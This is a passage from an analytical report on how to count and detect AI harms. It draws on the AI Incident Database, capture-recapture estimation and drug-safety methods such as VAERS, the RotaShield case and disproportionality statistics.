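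Entries also rarely explain what went wrong. The founders of the AI Incident Database modelled it on aviation, where professional investigators examine accidents and publish their findings, but the database consists mostly of newspaper articles. Its editors hoped that companies would fill the gap, and from 2023 they tagged reports that contained a response. Richards and colleagues found 163 such reports, spread over 48 incidents, and judged that only five were official statements from the company that had built or used the system. None of the five had enough technical detail for other developers to learn from. Richards and colleagues conclude that the database is more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react to AI harms than for learning why the systems failed.

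Paeth and colleagues doubt that even compulsory reporting would fill every gap, because a company may not have kept the relevant logs or a customer may have modified the system. Saying that AI caused a harm also means claiming that the harm would not have happened without it, which often nobody can know. To account for this uncertainty, one set of labels in the database marks each technical cause as either "known" or "potential", so that researchers can leave out the guesses.

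Labels can mislead when researchers use them for a new purpose. Abraham and colleagues tried to weight autonomous-vehicle incidents by severity, using a rating of each incident's impact on national security. None of the 75 incidents was rated "severe", though they included fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the rating probably measures something other than physical harm.

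The choice of sources adds a further bias. Richards and colleagues found that the articles were almost exclusively in English. They also noticed seven entries about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and suspected that this concentration might reflect the interests of a few editors. The editors have since searched more widely. Besides the Kosovo cases, they added a Swiss newspaper's German-language report in September 2026 about a man who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack. Each search of this kind improves the collection but makes the counts harder to compare over time.

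### Trackers for one kind of case

Some databases avoid part of this problem by covering only one subject. Paeth and colleagues mention the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database and the Database of AI Litigation, and see specialised collections as one way to handle recurring harms.

The main advantage is a case definition that people will apply consistently. People can easily disagree about whether AI "allegedly played a part in harm". Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between people who labelled the incidents, but did not eliminate them. By contrast, if the rule is "a court filing that cites a decision that does not exist", a law librarian can check it in minutes, and two librarians will almost always agree.

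Errors in court filings are also well documented, because the court keeps the filing and a judge's order often states what was wrong with it. At least nine of the entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 concern false citations and similar errors in legal filings or rulings. A specialised tracker could search court records directly and find cases that no journalist had covered. It could also calculate the number of cases per filing, since courts already count filings. The total would still be too low, because an invented citation is discovered only if a judge or the opposing lawyer looks it up, though opposing lawyers have a good reason to do so.

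Wrongful arrests after face recognition are almost as easy to define but much harder to find. The person arrested knows that the police have the wrong suspect, but may not know that software suggested the name. One of the database's 2026 entries concerns a Maryland woman whom police allegedly arrested on such a lead in June 2021, nearly five years earlier. A clear definition helps people decide whether a known case counts, but doesn't help them discover new ones.

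A narrow tracker also can't catch a harm that nobody has thought of. No one would have set up a register of bromide poisonings caused by chatbots before the first patient appeared. General databases are better for noticing a new kind of case, and specialised ones for counting it afterwards. A specialised database might now be worthwhile for AI medical notes, with a definition such as "a statement in a patient's record that the AI tool added and that nobody said during the appointment". A reviewer could check the record against a recording of the appointment if the clinic had kept one.

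### Estimating what two databases both missed

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method is called capture-recapture, and in principle it can also estimate how many incidents are missing from two databases. Suppose database A lists 60 wrongful arrests, database B lists 40, and 12 arrests appear in both:

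| | In B | Not in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Not in A | 28 | unknown | |
| Total | 40 | | |

Database A contains 12 of B's 40 cases, or 30 percent. If B's cases are a fair sample of all wrongful arrests, then A should contain about 30 percent of the total as well. Since A has 60 cases, the total should be about 200. As a formula:

estimated total = (cases in A × cases in B) / cases in both

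The two databases list 88 different arrests between them, so they would have missed about 112. Even if every assumption holds, this estimate is rough, because with only 12 matches, chance could easily move the estimated total by 75 in either direction.

The crucial assumption is independence, which means that a case in A is no more likely than any other case to be in B. Databases that rely on the news violate it badly. Suppose there were 200 wrongful arrests, but newspapers covered only 80 of them, and both databases use newspapers. A finds 60 of the 80. B finds 40 of the 80, without regard to which ones A has, so half of A's cases, or 30, appear in both. The formula then gives 60 × 40 / 30 = 80, which is the number of arrests that newspapers covered and leaves out the other 120. The MIT tracker is an extreme example because it takes every case from the AI Incident Database. The two overlap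 completely, so the formula would imply that they had missed nothing.

Other errors make the estimate too high. Counting the overlap requires recognising the same arrest in both databases, which is difficult if one of them has merged several arrests into a single entry. If four of the 12 matches went unnoticed, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300. For the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, shared news sources would make the estimate too low, while composite entries and late articles filed as new events could make it too high. Finding out which error is larger would require checking the cases one by one.

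Capture-recapture would work better with a second list not drawn from the news. For wrongful arrests, that might be the files of public defenders, who represent clients whether or not the press covers their cases.

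## Voluntary reports of harm from medicines and vaccines

Doctors can report harms that the news never covers, and since the 1960s national authorities have asked them to do this for medicines. Under voluntary reporting, which drug-safety specialists call spontaneous reporting, an authority waits for doctors, patients and companies to send in suspected cases. These schemes miss most of the harm, but they have detected rare reactions that no single doctor could have recognised.

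### Why trials miss rare harms

If a drug seriously harms one person in 10,000, there is a 74 percent chance that a trial of 3,000 people will produce no cases. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the company would need about 30,000 volunteers. Even then, a single case would prove little if people also get the illness without the drug.

Clinical trials were too small to reliably detect that RotaShield could cause intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment of the bowel folds into the next. RotaShield was the first vaccine that American regulators licensed against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. According to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one child in 2,000 to 3,000 develops intussusception before the age of one for reasons unrelated to the vaccine.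 In 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines, it affected five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 who received a placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant. CDC later estimated that RotaShield caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, so even if every vaccinated infant in those trials had received it, only one or two extra cases would have been expected.

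The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines ran trials with more than 60,000 infants each. According to the FDA's Sentinel Initiative, which monitors medical products after approval, this was enough to detect a risk of intussusception, a form of bowel obstruction, as large as RotaShield's. The trials found no increase, but once the vaccines were in wide use, monitoring in several countries found roughly one to six extra cases per 100,000 children. At three per 100,000, a trial that vaccinated 30,000 infants would have about one extra case.

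### How a report becomes a signal

National reporting schemes grew out of the thalidomide disaster of 1961, in which a drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants (Schreier, Yazdani and colleagues, *Application of Language Models for the Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*). The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark set up the first schemes in the 1960s (*Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*). The World Health Organization then started an international programme, and national centres now send their reports to its shared database, VigiBase. A country with two cases of a suspected reaction can check whether other countries have reported it.

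Suppose an American paediatrician treats an infant for a blocked bowel five days after a vaccination and suspects a connection. She can report it without proof to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run together. By international convention, a valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and a suspected reaction. The VAERS form also has room for the patient's age, the manufacturer, the lot number and the dose in the series, according to *Death and Disability Reported with Cases of Vaccine Anaphylaxis*. Anyone may report, but manufacturers must pass on every adverse event they hear about, and health professionals must report certain kinds of event.

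Staff then translate her description into terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), a standard vocabulary that lets a computer group "blocked bowel" with other doctors' words for the same condition. The infant's parents and the manufacturer may have reported the case too. CDC's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) Publications* notes that several sources sometimes report the same event, so staff have to link these reports before counting cases. Staff may also ask the hospital for medical records.

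Analysts next use statistics to compare each combination of vaccine and event with the rest of the database, looking for those reported unusually often. For COVID-19 vaccines, the CDC planned automated tables of all reports and a clinical review of reports of selected events such as death, stroke and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Reviewers check the diagnosis, the timing and other possible causes. If the vaccine still seems a possible cause, the authorities may commission a study, warn doctors, change the label or suspend the product, but they rarely determine the cause from the reports alone.

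Language models may speed up the early steps of processing reports. Schreier and colleagues found 33 papers on using them to detect adverse events after approval, for example by extracting symptoms from free text and matching them to MedDRA terms. Few developers had tested their models on outside data, and coding reports faster does not help detect harms that nobody reports.

### How much goes unreported

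Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for adverse reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting scheme. A median of 94 percent of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent. For serious reactions, the median was 80 percent in general practice and 95 percent in hospitals.

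If 94 percent of cases are missing from the reports, the true number of cases is 17 times the number reported. The multiplier is less than six if 82 percent are missing and 50 if 98 percent are missing. The spread in reporting rates is therefore a bigger problem for estimating the true number than the low average rate.

Even severe reactions to medicines can go unreported. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's scheme received reports of only 4 percent of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin detach. But an Australian hospital reported the reactions of 71.6 percent of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

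Vaccine reports vary just as much. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020) divides the rate of reports to VAERS by the rate of cases in studies of medical records. Its results, with two earlier estimates that it cites, include:

| Harm | Vaccine | Share reported to VAERS |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) | Influenza | 13% |
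| Anaphylaxis | 2009 H1N1 pandemic influenza | 76% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | 2012–13 seasonal influenza | 12% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | Human papillomavirus | 64% |
| Intussusception | Rotavirus | 47% |
| Paralytic polio | Oral polio | 68% |

The shares in the first two rows differ almost sixfold, even though both concern the same reaction to similar products, reported to the same scheme. The attention the pandemic vaccine received probably explains much of the gap.

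The rotavirus figure comes from *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001), which applied capture-recapture to VAERS and two studies that had found cases independently. It matched infants by birth date, sex, state, vaccination date and diagnosis date. Few AI incident databases record enough detail to match cases this well.

*Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) compares the number of adverse drug events in the FDA's database with the number predicted from prescribing data and known reaction rates. For statins, the database contained between 0.01 and 44 percent of the predicted events, depending on the type of event. For some other drugs the share exceeded 100 percent, so either the predictions were too low or the reports included duplicates and events that the drug had not caused.

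### Why doctors and patients stay silent

In 1976 the drug-safety researcher William Inman described doctors' reasons for not reporting as "seven deadly sins". *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) looked for an expanded list of these reasons in 65 studies. Ignorance, such as believing that only serious reactions need reporting, appeared in 86 percent of the studies, and "lethargy", which includes lack of time, in 85 percent. In the studies that gave figures, an average of 38 percent of respondents cited ignorance and 33 percent cited lethargy. These averages may be too low, because people who don't fill in reporting forms may not fill in surveys either, and no study described the people who didn't respond.

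Two less common reasons for not reporting matter more for diffuse harms, because a doctor who waits to be sure, or to see a second patient, may never report. In 45 percent of the studies, some professionals feared looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion, and in 28 percent some believed that a single case could not add to medical knowledge.

Fear of blame or legal trouble appeared in 30 of the 44 more recent studies reviewed in *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* (Ishaqui, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026). Poor access to forms or computers was a problem in 62 percent of the studies from low- and middle-income countries and 28 percent of those from rich countries. García-Abeijon and colleagues found that training increases reporting but that the effect fades. Lack of feedback probably discourages reporting too. The CDC tells people who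 report to VAERS that the confirmation letter may be the only reply they get.

Patients may not know that a reporting scheme exists, or may assume that their doctor will report. They may also mistake a drug reaction for a symptom of their illness and so not report it.

### RotaShield

American regulators licensed RotaShield on 31 August 1998. Because five cases of intussusception had occurred in the trials, the package insert listed it as a possible side effect and VAERS already had a search term for it, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. Investigators therefore knew to look for it before the first report arrived.

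CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* describes 15 cases that VAERS had received from seven states by 7 July 1999. X-rays or similar imaging had confirmed all 15. Eight infants needed surgery, and one of them lost 18 centimetres of bowel, but all 15 recovered. Thirteen had fallen ill after the first of three doses, and 12 had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

CDC then worked out how many cases would occur in the week after vaccination by chance. Doctors had given an estimated 1.5 million doses, and before the vaccine's introduction 51 infants per 100,000 went to hospital with intussusception each year:

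1,500,000 doses × 1/52 of a year × 51/100,000 per year ≈ 15 cases

VAERS had only 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June, which was not alarming in itself, but CDC knew that doctors report only some cases and that the true number might be much larger. The timing of the cases also suggested a link to the vaccine, though doctors are more likely to blame a vaccine given last week than one given two months ago.

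Investigators turned to sources that did not depend on a doctor's suspicion. Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group, searched its Northern California records and found nine cases, three of them in vaccinated infants. After adjustment for age, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants. This estimate rested on a single case, and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Investigators in Minnesota found 18 cases, including five in vaccinated infants, all of whom had fallen ill within two weeks of a dose.

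The evidence from the three sources was consistent but not conclusive. In July 1999, CDC advised doctors to postpone vaccination until November. The delay did little harm because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

Larger studies followed. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002) describes one that compared infants with and without intussusception in 19 states and estimated one extra case per 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. Another, at ten managed-care organisations, estimated the risk at one in 11,073. CDC concluded that the risk in the two weeks after the first dose was 20 to 30 times the normal level. On 22 October its advisory committee withdrew the recommendation to use RotaShield, and the manufacturer took it off the market that month.

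Some researchers doubted that the risk was so large. New York's hospital records showed no noticeable rise in intussusception after the vaccine's introduction, and a ten-state study found that admissions rose by only about 1 percent, or 4 percent after allowing for an earlier decline. But a small risk is hard to detect in statewide totals. If 28 percent of infants received the vaccine and it caused one extra case per 10,000 of them, a normal rate of four per 10,000 would rise by just 7 percent. The comparisons of individual infants are better evidence because they focus on the few days when the risk was high. Specialists at a 2001 workshop settled on an extra risk of about one in 10,000.

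RotaShield's harm was unusually easy to detect. Intussusception is distinctive and sends infants to hospital, and it came within days of a dose. The number of doses was also roughly known, though a later estimate of one million would reduce the number of cases expected by chance from 15 to 10. A vaccine that slightly raised the risk of a common illness years later could have harmed many more children without anyone noticing.

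### Publicity and the age of a product

By December 1999, VAERS had received reports of 98 confirmed cases, according to *Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine* (2001). Doctors had largely stopped giving the vaccine in July, so most of the increase must be late reports of earlier cases. If the 98 were 47 percent of all cases, the 15 reports in early July covered only about 7 percent. Some reports would have arrived late without publicity, but the jump is good evidence of stimulated reporting, which helped investigators in this case.

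Another example is cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that could cause severe muscle breakdown. After a letter warned American doctors, the estimated share of cases reported to the FDA rose from 14.8 to 35 percent. This is stronger evidence than a rise in the number of reports, because the estimate accounts for the number of cases. However, most FDA safety alerts do not seem to produce a clear surge in reporting.

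Reports may also decline as a product ages. In the 1980s J.C.P. Weber noticed that British reports on new anti-inflammatory drugs peaked around the end of the second year on the market and then fell. If doctors reported only reactions they considered new or unexpected, reports would follow this pattern even if the harm continued. But reports to the FDA on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010 mostly did not follow it. An analyst should therefore check for both effects in each product's data instead of applying a standard correction.

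### What an AI scheme would lack

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI and argues that existing regulators could act on many of the risks it uncovers. A scheme like VAERS would probably work best for AI harms that resemble intussusception, such as a poisoning soon after a chatbot's advice. Even for these harms, the people running it would have less information than VAERS staff have.

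Every dose of RotaShield had the same design, and the report form asked for the lot number. But a chatbot's answer depends on the model version, the instructions from the company that deployed it and the conversation so far, and a user may know only the conversation. Fifteen reports about "ChatGPT" could concern several systems, some of which the company has already replaced. Frequent updates could also help investigators if the company published their dates, because a jump in reports just after an update would be a clue.

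Chatbot use also has no known dose. A user may exchange thousands of messages over a year, with no obvious day to start counting the delay before a harm. However, an AI company can count its total conversations far more precisely than RotaShield's manufacturer could count vaccinated infants, so outsiders lack this number mainly because companies don't publish it.

When an infant with a blocked bowel goes to hospital, a doctor can look up recent vaccinations. The man with bromide poisoning also went to hospital, but medical records have no standard place for chatbot use, so a doctor has to think to ask about it. People who lose money or a benefit because of an AI system may go to a bank, a lawyer or nobody at all. A reporting scheme for AI that relied on doctors would miss most of these cases, so it would also need to recruit other professions, which have no habit of reporting.

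Finally, AI has no counterpart to MedDRA that everyone uses. MedDRA could describe a patient's injury, but an AI report also needs a standard term for what the system did, such as inventing a fact in a medical note or encouraging a delusion. Without one, two people could describe the same failure so differently that a search for one report would miss the other. Standard terms would not remove every difficulty. *Lessons learned from annotation of VAERS reports on adverse events* (Sankaranarayanapillai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes limitations in MedDRA found while working through 282 vaccine reports.

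## Statistics that pick out unusual combinations in reports

VigiBase received more than 2.7 million reports in 2019 (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021, *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*), too many for anyone to read and compare. Drug-safety agencies therefore use software to look for *disproportionality*, where a product and an event appear together in reports more often than expected if the two were unrelated. The method doesn't need sales or usage figures, so it could suit AI products, whose makers rarely publish such figures.

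### The two-by-two table

Suppose a public scheme has collected 10,000 reports about AI assistants. Assistant A accounts for 400 of them, and 12 of those allege dangerous medication advice. Of the 9,600 reports about other assistants, 40 allege the same.

| | Dangerous medication advice | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 12 (*a*) | 388 (*b*) | 400 |
| Other assistants | 40 (*c*) | 9,560 (*d*) | 9,600 |
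| Total | 52 | 9,948 | 10,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* compares the share of A's reports that concern medication advice with the same share for the other assistants:

[a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 3% / 0.42% = 7.2

The *reporting odds ratio* uses odds instead of shares:

(a × d) / (b × c) = (12 × 9,560) / (388 × 40) ≈ 7.4

The two ratios are close whenever the event makes up a small share of all reports.

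The *information component* starts from the number of reports one would expect if A were typical. Medication advice accounts for 52 of the 10,000 reports, so A's 400 reports should include 400 × 52 / 10,000 = 2.08 of them. The information component is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected reports, usually with 0.5 added to each count:

log₂(12.5 / 2.58) ≈ 2.3

Zero means that the observed number equals the expected number, and each additional point means a doubling.

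These statistics solve part of the exposure problem. If A gained enough users to double its complaints of every type, it would have 24 medication reports out of 800, and the proportional reporting ratio would still be 7.2. The ratio would also stay the same if A's users were just more willing to complain. But it wouldn't change if A became twice as harmful in every respect either, because the method can only show that A has an unusual mix of complaints.

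### Small counts and thresholds

A ratio based on one or two reports is unreliable. If the expected count for a rarely reported product and a rare event is 0.01, a single report makes the ratio 100. Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts reduces it to 1.5 / 0.51, or about 3. If there are 100 reports and one was expected, the ratio is also 100, but the same correction only reduces it to 67.

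This is a simple form of Bayesian *shrinkage*. The analyst starts by assuming that the product and the event are unrelated, and changes that view only as far as the reports justify. *Challenges and Opportunities of Real-World Data*, an analysis plan for a study of multiple sclerosis drugs, describes shrinkage as pulling estimates towards no association when counts are low. *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation* presents the information component, which Bate, Lindquist and Edwards developed in the 1990s for the World Health Organization's database. The database then held nearly two million reports, and an expert panel had been searching it for signals.

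Analysts then apply a threshold. A lists of common rules appears in Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, and assistant A passes all three of these:

| Statistic | Usual rule | Assistant A |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional reporting ratio | At least 2, with chi-squared of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 7.2, 45 and 12 |
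| Either ratio | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 1, and at least 3 reports | 3.8 and 12 |
| Information component | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 | 1.3 |

Chi-squared measures how far the counts in the table are from those expected if the product and event were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than one time in 20.

The first rule comes from *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001), which tested it on British reports about the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports. The rule flagged 481 combinations of drug and event. Of these, 70 percent were known reactions, 13 percent were probably effects of the disease that the drug was treating, and 17 percent, or about 80 combinations, needed further evaluation.

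The thresholds in these rules are conventions, and an agency can change them to suit its staff and its data. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) states that the choice of threshold affects performance far more than the choice of statistic. To reduce false alarms, it recommends requiring more reports instead of a higher ratio, because a drug can cause a reaction without raising the risk of that reaction very much.

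### How the ratio can change when the harm does not

In every row of this table, assistant A gives dangerous medication advice exactly as often as before:

| What happens | Medication reports about A | Medication reports about others | Proportional reporting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 of 400 | 40 of 9,600 | 7.2 |
| A news story prompts 20 more medication reports about A | 32 of 420 | 40 of 9,600 | 18.3 |
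| A's maker fixes a billing fault, which removes 200 other complaints | 12 of 200 | 40 of 9,600 | 14.4 |
| A scandal prompts 300 medication reports about assistant B | 12 of 400 | 340 of 9,900 | 0.9 |
| Staff find that A's 12 medication reports concern only four cases | 4 of 392 | 40 of 9,600 | 2.4 |

The news story distorts the ratio so much because it concerns one product and one harm. If it had doubled medication reports about every assistant, the ratio would have fallen only from 7.2 to 7.0. An analyst who knows about the story can recalculate the ratio using only earlier reports, although the 20 new reports may still describe real cases.

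The scandal about assistant B illustrates *masking*. Reports about B make dangerous medication advice look common, so A no longer stands out. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a newer drug with a strong link to a reaction can hide the same reaction to an older drug. Analysts can recalculate the ratio without B, but they first have to suspect that B is masking A. Masking could be a serious problem for AI because a few companies have most of the users. If all assistants gave equally bad medication advice, perhaps because they had learned from similar data, every ratio would be about 1 and the software would flag none of them.

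Duplicate reports are common even in well-run databases. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* started with 21.6 million records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and removed 3.4 million that repeated a case number. Matching case numbers won't catch duplicates when a patient and a doctor report the same reaction separately, and Norén (2005) worked on a statistical model to find such pairs in the World Health Organization's database. Collections of news articles are especially prone to duplicates, since dozens of articles can describe a single incident. If assistant A had only four cases, it would fail the first two rules in the table of thresholds.

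Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. With 50 assistants and 200 types of event, there are 10,000 combinations to check. If each had a 2.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold by accident, the software would produce about 250 false alarms. The three-report minimum removes many of these, but people still have to review the rest. When Bate and colleagues tested their method on one quarterly update, 1,004 combinations passed the threshold. Of these, 307 involved potentially serious reactions, 53 of those concerned new drugs, and 12 of the 53 were missing from the standard references they checked.

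### Confounding and the comparison group

Assistant A might be popular with people who have chronic illnesses. If they ask about medicines seven times as often as other users, A could have a ratio of about 7 even though its answers are no worse than other assistants'. This is called confounding, where something other than the product's quality explains the association. Confounding can also hide a harm, as *Exploring the impact of design criteria for reference sets on performance evaluation* points out. An assistant used mainly by programmers might give terrible medication advice and receive few complaints about it.

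Hammad and colleagues give two examples of false alarms about medicines. Early analyses found unusually many reports of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, among people taking statins, but an FDA investigation and later studies found no increased risk. Other analyses linked a group of diabetes drugs, the SGLT2 inhibitors, to sudden kidney injury. The link disappeared when researchers compared the drugs with alternative treatments instead of with everything in the database, and later studies suggested that the drugs may protect the kidneys.

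One remedy is to compare A with other assistants for people with chronic illnesses. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* argues for choosing the comparison reports deliberately, as one would choose controls in a medical study. But when Khouri and colleagues compared each drug only with others in its therapeutic area, they missed more real reactions and raised more false alarms than when they used the whole database. Related drugs often cause the same reactions, which may explain the missed ones.

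Analysts can also calculate the ratio separately for each age group or country. The European Medicines Agency reports that this improves results in large international databases but may not help in small ones. Hammad and colleagues are more sceptical, because small subgroups produce unstable ratios and the reports often lack the details needed to rule out other explanations.

### Tests against known drug effects

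Khouri and colleagues tested the reporting odds ratio and the information component on 399 pairs of a drug and a reaction. Earlier research had classified 165 pairs as real and 234 as false. The reactions were heart attack, gastrointestinal bleeding, and sudden liver or kidney injury. Using VigiBase reports up to the end of 2019, they ran seven versions of the analysis, including these four:

| Reports included | Real reactions missed (of 165) | False pairs flagged (of 234) |
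|---|---|---|
| All reports in which the drug was a suspect | 59 | 17 |
| As above, but compared only with drugs in the same therapeutic area | 86 | 39 |
| Only reports from the drug's first five years on the market | 99 | 8 |
| Reports in which the patient took the drug, suspected or not | 40 | 88 |

These figures are for the reporting odds ratio, and the information component did about equally well. In the first version, the odds ratio flagged 64 percent of the real reactions (its sensitivity) and 7 percent of the false pairs. It classified only 162 of the 399 pairs correctly in all seven versions, so a researcher who wanted a particular result could often find an analysis that produced it. But real reactions typically crossed the threshold in five of the seven versions and false pairs in none, which is a good reason to run several analyses and count how many agree.

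Even with a 7 percent false-alarm rate, most flags can be wrong if few combinations are real. Suppose 100 of 10,000 combinations are real. At these rates, the software would flag 64 of them along with about 720 false ones, so only one flag in 12 would be correct. Evans and colleagues found a much higher share of correct flags, presumably because real reactions are far more common among the combinations that doctors report often.

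The test may understate how well the method detects rare, distinctive harms. Heart attacks and gastrointestinal bleeding are common without any drug, while Cutroneo and colleagues consider voluntary reports the best source for rare, serious events that are often caused by drugs. The test also does not show whether the method would have detected the reactions in time, because many were well known by 2019. A European Medicines Agency study addressed timing more directly. The statistical method found problems significantly earlier than routine monitoring in about 54 percent of the cases where there was an important reaction to find, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance Signal Detection Methods Help Detect Drug Safety Issues Earlier* (2010).

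The results for a drug's first five years are probably the most relevant to AI. Using only those years, Khouri and colleagues could not calculate an odds ratio for about half the pairs, mostly because the pair had fewer than three reports. AI companies often replace a model within months, which leaves even less time for reports to accumulate.

### Ratios that people read as risks

A proportional reporting ratio of 7.2 means that medication advice makes up about seven times as large a share of assistant A's complaints as of its competitors' complaints, not that A is seven times as dangerous. In the billing example, the ratio doubled because A's maker had fixed a different problem.

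Specialists disagree about how much the size of a ratio tells us about risk. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* argues that the odds ratio can estimate relative risk if analysts choose the comparison reports well. For assistant A, the 388 other complaints would have to reflect how much people use it. The European Medicines Agency also cites a correlation between these ratios and the relative risks found in proper studies. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) reply in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* that this correlation tends to be inflated and varies greatly with the drug and the reaction. They advise strongly against using the ratios to measure risk. Their advice seems right for AI, where nobody has checked whether complaints track use.

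Many researchers ignore such advice. Fusaroli and colleagues cite estimates that over 66 percent of published disproportionality analyses over-interpret their results, for example by claiming that a drug causes a reaction, and that over 75 percent omit details needed to repeat the analysis. They helped write a 14-item checklist for reporting these studies. Hammad and colleagues, who work for the drug company Takeda, doubt that a checklist is enough. They want regulators, academics and companies to agree on which early findings researchers should publish. Such an agreement could prevent needless alarm, but it would also give companies a say in what outsiders may publish about their products.

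### What AI reports would need

All of these tests used reports about medicines, so their error rates may not apply to AI incidents. But the method can work for other products. *Facial Skincare Adverse Event Atlas and Safety Signals From openFDA Cosmetic Reports* applied it to complaints about cosmetics and checked whether a few product names accounted for most of the reports behind a signal. An AI scheme would have to solve three problems before it could do the same.

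Reports would need to identify the product and its version. Suppose assistant A's 400 reports are split equally between an old version with two medication reports and a new one with ten. The new version has a ratio of 11.7 against all other reports, while the old one has a ratio of 2.0 and too few medication reports to cross the threshold. Investigators would know to look at what changed between the versions. But if users leave out the version, or staff enter the same product under several names, this pattern disappears.

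The scheme would also need a vocabulary of events. If staff split the 12 medication reports evenly among six terms, such as "wrong dose" and "unsafe combination", no term would reach the three-report minimum. If they filed all complaints about advice under "bad advice", the 12 reports might go unnoticed among those about tax and cooking. The European Medicines Agency found that the second most detailed level of MedDRA, a medical vocabulary, works well for screening. The agency suggests treating two terms as synonyms if someone reporting a single case could not reasonably be expected to choose between them.

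The third requirement is a broad pool of reports. According to the European Medicines Agency, the method assumes that the comparison reports cover a diverse selection of products, most of them unrelated to the event. A database limited to companion chatbots would violate this assumption for emotional dependence, because every product in it might cause the same harm. Adding image generators and self-driving cars would help, but then almost every chatbot would stand out for bad advice, because self-driving cars don't give advice. An analyst would probably need to compare a chatbot both with all AI products and with similar chatbots.

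The AI Incident Database has about 1,700 entries, which is probably enough for a trial, since Cutroneo and colleagues discuss databases with as few as 500 reports. Its reliance on news coverage is a bigger obstacle, because a high ratio could mean only that journalists associate a particular company with a particular harm.

### Clusters in place and time

The ratios can miss a sudden local problem because they usually combine reports from everywhere since the product's launch. A *scan statistic* looks for clusters of cases in a particular place and period. The software moves a window of varying size across a map and a calendar, and compares the number of cases in each window with the number expected there. To check whether chance could explain the most extreme window, it creates perhaps 999 artificial datasets in which the same number of cases fall at random according to the expected rates,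 and finds the most extreme window in each. If the real one is more extreme than at least 950 of these, chance is an unlikely explanation. Because each artificial dataset goes through the same search, the test accounts for the large number of windows examined.

A scan could detect a faulty update that affected one school district for a week. It would need the date and place of each harm, not just the date of the report, and an estimate of how many people used the product in each place. Without usage figures, the scan might only find the cities where the product is most popular. A local newspaper can also create a cluster by asking its readers for cases.

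For a chatbot, the model version or language may matter more than the user's location. *Methods for safety signal detection in healthcare* (Arnaud, 2017) lists the *tree-based scan statistic* among the methods used to search healthcare databases. This method arranges related diagnoses in a tree and checks each branch for an excess of cases, so the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance how broadly to define the harm. AI investigators could build a similar tree of companies, models and versions to search for a fault in one version or in everything a company makes.

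## Consumer complaints and manufacturers' reports about products

Investigators can trace a fault to one version of a product only if reports identify the version. Car regulators come close to having such reports. Every car sold in the United States has a unique identification number, which owners include in complaints to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA can also make manufacturers hand over their records. Even so, some deadly defects have gone unrecognised for years.

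### Who reports to which agency

Three federal agencies run the main American systems for reports about dangerous products:

| System | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA complaints | Owners and anyone else, voluntarily | Suspected safety problems with vehicles |
| NHTSA early-warning data | Manufacturers, every quarter | All death and injury claims, counts of complaints and warranty claims, and some technical reports |
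| SaferProducts.gov (Consumer Product Safety Commission) | Consumers, doctors and others, voluntarily | Harm, or a risk of harm, from consumer products |
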